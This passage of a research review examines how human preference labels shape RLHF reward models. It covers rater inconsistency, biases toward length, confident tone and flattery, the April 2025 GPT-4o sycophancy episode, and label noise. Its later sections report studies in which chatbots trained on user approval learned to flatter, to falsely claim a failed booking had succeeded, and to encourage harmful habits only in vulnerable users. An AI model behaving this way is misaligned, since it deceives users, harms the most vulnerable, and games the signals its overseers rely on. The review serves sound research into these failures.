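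These categories depend on the researchers' judgement. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk went into that category. We can't tell from the scores whether the person who gave 10, 50 and 100 had no opinion or wasn't paying attention. PRISM's raters also judged replies as part of longer conversations, so the same words may have deserved different scores in different contexts. And because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the figure of 25 out of 44 can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

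### Inattention, no opinion or a hard question?

PluriHarms offers a better test, because the same group of people rated both easy and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for the wording:

| Subject of both requests | Mean harm ratings | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
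| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Two random scores between 0 and 100 differ by more than 30 points 49% of the time. If raters had often clicked at random, far more than 5% should have contradicted themselves about Goldman Sachs, so random clicking at a steady rate can't explain the other two rows. The difficulty of the questions is a better explanation. However, inattentive raters may also give a low score to anything that looks harmless, which would hide their inattention on the easy pair.

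The average scores for the two reactor requests were 15 points apart, whereas random clicks would pull both towards the middle of the scale. The higher-scoring request asked how to raise a reactor's reactivity while "ignoring alarms". The other asked for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown, which a hurried reader might mistake for ordinary engineering. Skimming could explain the difference, but so could a careful judgement that the two requests aren't equally dangerous.

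Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as the main explanation because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. This rules out raters who never read anything but not lapses, since someone can pass a check and lose concentration ten questions later.

Repeating questions could separate the three explanations more clearly. Inattentive raters should contradict themselves on easy questions as well as hard ones. Raters without an opinion should often choose "don't know" if the form offers it. On hard questions, even careful raters should waver, mostly when the two answers are close in quality. This wavering is useful information. If a rater prefers A 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of 1.1 points, which correctly represents a weak preference.

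### What changes when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Ratings with a ratio well below 1 count as consistent, and a ratio near 1 means they vary as much as a random selection would.

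Judging raters' consistency by the variance of their ratings within a theme can penalise careful people. Suppose five requests in a theme range from mild to extreme. Someone who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a variance of 800, while someone who rates all five 90 has a variance of 0. The second person looks more consistent even if they ignored every difference between the requests.

The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points if both halves supplied the same number of ratings. The paper's summary incorrectly describes the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. Part of the gap may come from how inconsistency is measured, because people who rate nearly everything in a theme close to 100 have little room to vary.

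Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each request was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In their more detailed account, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only consistent raters, and 11 when they drew only inconsistent ones. The choice of raters can therefore change a small panel's verdict, but not necessarily for the better. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

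In their statistical model, after allowing for age, politics and other characteristics, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance in the inconsistency ratio, and differences between raters for only about a ninth. This suggests that a few bad raters aren't the main cause of inconsistency, and removing individual raters would leave most of the variation in place. Some topics may be harder to judge, or their requests may cover a wider range of severity.

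### Could distress change what raters prefer?

A rater's state of mind might also bias their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who work under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that comfort them. Such answers acknowledge feelings at once, offer strong validation and take longer to move on to advice. The strain might come from distressing conversations in the preference task, or carry over from other work, such as screening violent material.

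This is a hypothesis without data from preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and public sources don't show whether the same people also label preferences or whether strain changes their choices. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, since a distressed rater might just as easily become impatient with emotional language and prefer a short, practical answer.

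Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing material. They also predict that models trained on those raters' labels will become especially comforting in conversations about loss or loneliness, but not when someone asks a neutral factual question. They say their case would weaken if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and model version.

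Outsiders can look for the pattern in a model's answers, but finding it wouldn't show that distressed raters caused it, since a company might have made its model comforting on purpose. A direct test needs records of what each rater saw before each judgement, and usually only the companies that collect the labels could have those. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of distressing material from the effect of changes in the work itself, for instance by randomly assigning raters to distressing or neutral material before they all judge the same pairs of answers.

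## Which biases do raters and users pass on to language models?

Raters who read every answer carefully and click the right button can still teach a model a bad habit when many of them share a preference for something other than quality, such as length or praise. The reward model learns that preference from their labels, and reinforcement learning then exaggerates it.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

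Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it thinks of their business plan. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a candid answer has a quality of 1.0 and a flattering one has 0.7. Raters who judged only quality would choose the candid answer 57% of the time. But these raters enjoy flattery, which adds 0.5 to the flattering answer's score and raises it to 1.2. They therefore choose the flattering answer σ(0.2) = 55% of the time.

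If raters prefer the flattering answer by only 55 to 45, the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher, and the optimal policy multiplies its odds by exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is 7.4, so a model that began at 50:50 flatters the user 88% of the time. Without the bonus for flattery, it would have given the candid answer 95% of the time.

| KL coefficient β | Flattering answers, if the model starts at 50% | Flattering answers, if the model starts at 5% |
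|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 74% |

At β = 1, a model that starts at 50:50 ends up with the same split as the raters. Any smaller β exaggerates their preference.

The bonus matters most when two answers are close in quality. With a bonus of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the candid answer would still score 0.1 points higher, and the model would give it 73% of the time at β = 0.1. A general tendency to praise, like that of the trainers in earlier experiments, does no harm here if it raises both scores equally.

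### When does training amplify a bias?

Real models choose among countless answers, some of which agree with the user and some of which don't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes agreement more common. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy then changes the share of agreeing answers by

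Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. (Their paper defines β the other way up, so that a large β means strong optimisation.) The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have a larger exponential weight than the rest. In the business-plan example, the two weights are in the ratio 7.39 to 1. Their average is 4.19 and the covariance is 1.60, so the share rises by 1.60/4.19 = 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

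The shift also depends on how often the starting model agrees. The formula contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model agrees, and this factor is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never does. Training therefore does little to increase agreement in a model that already states the facts with high probability whatever the user believes.

Under weak optimisation, the direction of the change depends only on which group of answers has the higher average score, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can decide it. Suppose every candid answer scores 0.5, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 2. The agreeing answers average only 0.2, and at β = 1 a model that starts at 50:50 stays there almost exactly. With stronger optimisation, it agrees 70% of the time at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.1, because the answers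 that score 2 outweigh all the others.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average scores back to the raters. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward favours agreement exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if they choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.11, and the reward favours correction.

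The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and generated 64 answers to each prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

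They then let a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the model agreed more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. This supports the theory's account of optimisation, and it also means the same reward discouraged agreement on most prompts. The experiment started from finished reward models, so it doesn't show that raters caused the gap.

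### Length

Longer answers can be better because they contain more information, which makes a bias towards length hard to measure. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a small language model on three sets of preferences. To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length and measured the improvement within each group. They also trained a version rewarded only for answers close to a target length.

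| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human labellers | Upvotes on a website | Generated automatically |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
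| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from thousands of preferences. Language models judged the results in place of people, and the researchers warn that such judges may themselves favour long answers.

But length alone did not determine the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of the time. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to add content to write longer answers.

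*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the data. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues that made reward models rely less on length. The models' overall accuracy fell, and they failed more than twice as often on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer.

Some developers now have a program mark answers against a checklist instead of asking people which they prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) found that answers grew longer under this method too. Items that required an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the marks, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them. Length showed no relationship with satisfying items that required an answer to leave something out.

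### Confident tone

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether this makes raters miss errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and collected 1,500 answers in various styles. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

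The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. They also wrongly reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In a similar experiment, the team mixed in answers to the wrong question, and crowdworkers gave these lower ratings more than 97% of the time. They also judged these answers less factual, although the instructions told them to assess facts regardless of the question. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how they judged accuracy, just as a confident tone did.

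A factual error may have little effect on a preference label even when raters notice it. In the same experiment, refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than getting facts wrong. Training on such scores rewards a model more for answering confidently than for admitting that it doesn't know.

Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68. This may partly reflect real quality, since a writer who knows the answer has good reason to sound sure. The same may be true of complex language, since the researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers. Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that training passes the bias on. Llama 2, which was trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality ratings, but it also differed from them in many other ways.

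### Lists, jargon and the order of answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to change one feature of an answer at a time. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, such as a list, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Because they compared one rewrite with another, any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. They did this for 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair.

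Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and differed from the human majority in only about 15% of cases, so people must usually have preferred the list too. A list may be easier to read when a question has several separate answers. It becomes a fault when a model uses one for an argument that needs connected prose.

Jargon and vagueness produced much more disagreement, and reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half of those pairs. Across all five features in the study, a feature's correlation with human choices averaged −0.12, while its correlation with a reward model's choices averaged +0.36.

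A reward model can therefore have a stronger bias than the people it is meant to imitate. One reason may be that a feature such as technical vocabulary is easier to recognise than the expertise that often accompanies it. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the cases where only one answer had it. For lists the figure was 65.5%. However, the people who judged the rewrites had not supplied the training labels, so part of the gap may be a difference between the two groups.

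The order in which a rater sees two answers can also affect which one they choose. Suppose A is one point better than B, but being shown first also adds a point. Raters choose A 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, the average is 69%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.8. Some information is lost, but A still scores higher than B.

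A fixed order is more harmful. If raters favor the answer on the left and a website always puts the new model's answer there, the bias always helps the new model. The reward model sees only the text, so it may learn to reward whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, such as its exclamation marks. Shuffling the answers prevents this. Some reward models read both answers together and could develop a position bias of their own. Meta's developers avoid this for their chat characters by randomly placing the better answer first or second in the training data (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*).

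### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy includes both praising users and accepting their beliefs, and raters may respond differently to each. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of existing preference data, first released by Sharma and colleagues in 2023, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

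Bharadwaj and colleagues found no such preference for flattery. Their questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and people chose the sycophantic rewrites, which agreed effusively, only about half the time. The rewrites may have been too effusive to appeal to the raters, who were also reading praise meant for someone else.

The same study tested the commercial language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and they chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result counts against Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that feedback from AI systems could avoid human bias, because replacing the study's human raters with these models would have made the bias worse.

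A model should agree with a user who correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so Shapira and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the user is wrong. A rater who doesn't know the capital can't tell whether the model's agreement is sycophantic.

### Does it matter who the raters are?

A rater may favour agreement out of kindness to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues expect the second cause to be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. If you believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, you will probably ask the question with Sydney in mind and then mark down the correct answer, Canberra. A separate labeller might know better. Shapira and colleagues call this a conjecture and haven't tested it. If they are right, ratings from a chatbot's own users should favour sycophantic answers more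 than ratings from separate paid labellers do.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sap and colleagues, who found that raters' identities and beliefs also influenced which posts they labelled as toxic. They also cite Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people more closely than those of others. A team of raters drawn from one such group might agree closely on its labels and still misjudge what other users want.

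In the comparison by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed errors that the researchers caught, so the result also depends partly on who the raters are. But the researchers knew what the experiment was about, and they call their own labels a useful estimate, not an unbiased standard.

Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favoured answers in English when users wrote in Hindi. After they collected extra preference labels and changed the training data, the rate of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult examples. They don't say whether the bias came from raters or from the model they started with.

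### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

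OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI is more certain about some parts of its explanation than others:

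| Claim | How firmly OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Stated as fact |
| User feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers | Stated as fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Each change contributed to sycophancy in combination with the others | An early assessment that it "may have" |
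| Memory made sycophancy worse | True in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The main signal could lose influence, even if it stayed the same, when users' ratings are given more weight. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points overall. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. At β = 0.1, a model that initially gave each answer half the time would end up flattering users 2% of the time under the first weighting and 88% under the second.

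Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether something like this happened, because the company published neither the weights nor any ablations (experiments that repeat the training with one change left out). An ablation without the thumbs signal would show how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. Without that result, the case is good evidence that OpenAI considers such ratings a risk, but weaker evidence that they caused the failure.

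It is also unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter account, describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of shaping the model, and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI may have already used the ratings in some other way and only made them a separate reward in April.

The update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in such trials. If users tend to reward flattery, a trial that relies on their ratings will favour the same fault as the training did.

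Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it either. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision, and said that it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release.

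### Who clicks, and what a click leaves out

Paid labellers judge whatever the developer gives them, while users choose what to rate and when, and usually rate nothing. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart (a "Love" reaction) to about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave one as they said goodbye.

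To train a reward model on these reactions, the team labelled a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. Messages that got no reaction therefore counted as negative examples, even though 999 users in 1,000 don't react, whether the message is good or bad. The team raised the proportion of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%, which gave the model more positive examples but no information about the users who hadn't clicked.

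A click also doesn't record its reason. A heart on "Good luck with the interview!" might be for the sentence, the hour of useful advice before it, or the user's own good mood. Nie and colleagues, who studied thumbs-up reactions on Meta's chat characters, describe several ways in which this can mislead a reward model:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The reward model then favours long answers over questions.
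- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so pleasantries get the credit.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A reward model can predict clicks by recognising the activity, without judging the answer.
- If the user was already pleased earlier in the conversation, the reward model may give a high score to whatever comes next.

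In the first two, the reward goes to the latest message instead of the one that prompted it. Both are versions of the delay problem in TAMER, but a user's delay can last a whole conversation.

Users' reactions still contain useful information. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can also know things that labellers don't, such as whether a suggested repair fixed the dishwasher.

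### What happens when a model trains on users' approval

Han and colleagues tested the effect on real users. They trained three versions of a Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
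| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model's average score predicted how often users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The models trained on this reward learned to collect hearts. They became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the version trained with the highest weight on this reward sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still talking.

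The 28% increase looks smaller in absolute terms, since hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The whole model's manner changed, but almost all messages still received no heart. According to the paper's summary, the method maintained helpfulness and safety. That is a fair description of the lower-weight version, at least for helpfulness, but not of the version that produced the 28% increase.

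Response length hardly changed, because the team had made sure that the reward model's scores had little to do with length. The language model still picked up the habit of saying goodbye.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for more serious harm. They had a chatbot talk with users simulated by other language models, which rated its answers. They then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process several times. In one scenario, the chatbot had to book a ticket but the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

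In another scenario, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Even a small minority of users can be enough for a chatbot to learn to treat them differently. Suppose that 98% of users like sensible advice and the most vulnerable 2% like encouragement, and that users give +1 to the kind of answer they like and −1 to the other kind. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. One that tells the two groups apart and gives each the answer it likes averages 1.00. Training that maximises average approval will push the chatbot towards this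 third behaviour, although the extra 0.04 comes entirely from the most vulnerable users.

Paid labellers are harder to exploit in this way than users. A model usually has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on labellers in general. But a user reveals a lot about themselves in the conversation and may then rate the reply.

Some harmful behaviour was to be expected, because Williams and colleagues wrote some of the simulated users to reward it. They also acknowledge that one of their scenarios is unrealistic. The more informative results are that the behaviour emerged within a few rounds in a model that had already been through safety training, and that the model could confine it to so few people. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained therapy model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.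 It is not known whether real users' ratings would have the same effect, and this would be hard to test ethically.

### How one developer now uses such ratings

Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and tried models that predicted several kinds of user behaviour, including thumbs-up reactions and whether a person would continue the conversation. The predicted thumbs-up scores broadly matched trained labellers' preferences between versions. But the team judged the scores unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could exploit their biases.

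Labellers' preferences supply the main reward. Predictions of user behaviour only help to rank answers the chatbot has already written, and the best of these become training examples. This limits how far training can optimise the chatbot for clicks, because the chatbot can't keep trying new ways to get them during that step.

A failed update contributed to this caution. The reward model for user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet in a test with real users, one of the team's two measures of engagement hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The chatbot also used far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot has learned to score well on the reward model instead of pleasing people.

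However, the team aims to increase engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much. Engagement can rise because conversations are good or because they are hard to leave, and the team's measures don't separate the two. Using ratings to raise engagement therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better advice.

Nie and colleagues also found a bias that didn't come from the reward. They removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding emojis couldn't raise the chatbot's score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so a model that becomes more cheerful during training may not have learned this from its raters.

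## How many preference labels are wrong, and how much do they harm a reward model?

Most preference datasets have no correct answers to check the labels against, so researchers can only estimate how many labels are wrong. Some compare raters with each other. Others look for labels that contradict a model's prediction or, in simulated tasks, the task's own reward. The estimates range from 1% to 60%, partly because these methods count different things as errors.

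### How often raters agree

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, five labellers answered the same question in 5% of cases. Two of the researchers then answered a sample of 100 of these questions themselves. Each question asked for the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues report these rates:

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Summaries of Reddit posts |
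|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, which conflicts with these more detailed results. If the detailed results are right, labellers agreed with each other about summaries more than with the researchers. The labellers may have shared a habit that the researchers lacked, such as checking for copied sentences, but the sample is too small to be sure.

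Many later studies offer only two answers, which raises the chance level to 50%. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared two machine judges, the language model GPT-4.1-mini and a reward model called UltraRM. The two agreed 69% of the time on 512 prompts. To compare this with the older figures, we can calculate how far each rate lies between chance and perfect agreement:

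(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

This gives 38% for the machine judges and 49% for two researchers judging cheerful text, so the researchers agreed more closely despite their lower raw figure of 62%. It gives only 17% for two labellers judging cheerful text.

The same agreement rate can come from very different error rates. Suppose one of the four texts is the best, and each labeller picks it with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²/3. For this to equal 38%, p must be 56%, so 44% of the labels would be wrong. Now suppose instead that 56% of careful readers prefer one text and the rest divide evenly among the other three. Two of them would also agree 38% of the time, but none of the labels would be wrong.

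### Labels that a program flags as wrong

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used an open-source program called Cleanlab to look for errors in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People (votes on Reddit) | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
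| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |

Cleanlab uses a classifier that predicts each label without having trained on that example. In its basic form, Cleanlab first calculates the classifier's average confidence for each label. Suppose answers labelled "bad" get an average probability of 70% of being bad. If an answer labelled "good" gets a 75% probability of being bad, Cleanlab flags its label as a likely error because 75% is above that average.

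This method assumes that the classifier is usually right when it is confident. If most raters favour long answers, the classifier learns to favour them too, and Cleanlab may flag the labels of the few raters who do not share the bias. The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, not on the particular example. Pan and colleagues reject this assumption for preference data because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement.

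The two highest figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, have a further problem. Both datasets record which of two answers people preferred, but Pan and colleagues treat each label as a judgment of a single answer, and they don't say in their method description how they converted the pairs. They probably marked every preferred answer as good and every rejected one as bad, since their 321,600 labels for HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set.

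If the classifier scores each answer separately, Cleanlab would flag many correct labels, because a mediocre answer is labeled good when it is compared with a terrible one. Suppose that answer quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and raters always choose the better of two answers. An answer of quality q then wins with probability q, which is also the best prediction a classifier could make. The average predicted probability of winning among winners is 2/3, as is the average predicted probability of losing among losers. Cleanlab uses these averages as thresholds, so it would flag winners with a quality below 1/3 and losers with a quality above 2/3. These are 11% of all labels, although the raters made no mistakes.

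The rule flags a larger share of labels when one answer on its own gives little clue to whether it won, because the predictions then cluster around 50%. The share can reach nearly half, and SHP's 48% is close to this limit. So HH-RLHF's 39% and SHP's 48% may reflect the conversion more than the raters, and they are poor evidence that people chose wrongly that often.

The low figures may also be misleading. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, and the classifier may favor the same kinds of responses as that model. The classifier flags few labels if they are easy to predict or if it rarely predicts a different label with high confidence, and either can happen even when the labels are wrong.

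### When a task has its own reward

In a simulated task, researchers can check people's choices against the task reward. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, using two datasets in which people had compared short clips of a robot hand manipulating a pen. In one dataset 60% of the labels contradicted the task reward, and in the other 55% did.

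Someone choosing at random would contradict the reward only half the time, so carelessness can't explain the 60%. If the reward is the right standard, a developer would do better to reverse every label. It seems more likely that the raters were judging something else. They may have preferred smooth movements, for example, while the reward measured how close the pen was to its target. Yang and colleagues call the labels exceptionally noisy, but a label that contradicts the task reward is an error only if the rater was trying to judge what the reward measures.

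Robots trained on these labels still did well. They scored 70 on the first dataset, compared with 76 for a rival method, and 89 on the second, compared with 75. In a separate test with simulated four-legged robots, performance dropped when Yang and colleagues reversed close to half of the labels at random. If the pen labels were as bad as labels with 60% flipped at random, training on them should have failed.

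One explanation is that the labels didn't matter much. These robots learned from a fixed collection of recordings, and training for the pen task also rewarded them for imitating those recordings. A learner that stays close to competent examples can do well even with a wrong reward, a tendency researchers call the survival instinct. Yang and colleagues ran their main tests on other tasks to avoid this effect. The pen scores therefore don't show that people's labels were better than the 60% suggests.

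### Is disagreement error?

Pan and colleagues assume that each answer has a true rating and count any other label as an error, even if the rater merely interpreted the instructions differently. Ziegler and colleagues take a different view of their own labels, because careful raters can disagree about which fault in a summary matters most.

There is good evidence that some disagreement is error. A summary that swaps two people's names is wrong whatever the reader values. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed factual errors that the researchers caught. Ziegler's team also agreed with each other much more often than the labellers did on the same kind of text. If the disagreement came only from the texts, the two groups should have disagreed about equally.

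But the researchers had designed the task together and may have shared tastes, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right. People also disagree on questions with no single right answer, such as how blunt a doctor should be or whether a eulogy should contain jokes. A developer who treats the less common answer as an error will train a model that suits only the majority.

Treating every disagreement as a difference in values is no better, because careless labels then count as real opinions in training. The best way to handle a disagreement depends on the question. If the answers differ on a fact, someone can look it up. If they differ in tone, asking the same people again can help separate real preferences from slips and from the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

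*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes many failures of reward models to both noisy, subjective labels and neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts, such as rewarding length. Its reward model represents each answer by a range of possible values instead of a single one, to account for ambiguity in people's preferences. This avoids treating every unusual label as a mistake, but it doesn't identify which labels are mistakes.

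### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose the true score of answer A is Δ points higher than that of B. Careful raters choose A with probability σ(Δ). If each label then flips with probability ε, the recorded share of labels for A is

(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)).

For Δ = 2, careful raters choose A 88% of the time. With ε = 0.2, A's recorded share falls to 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73%. The reward model learns a gap equal to the log odds of that share, ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, so the flips have cut the gap by about half.

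| True gap | Learned gap, ε = 0.1 | Learned gap, ε = 0.2 | Learned gap, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

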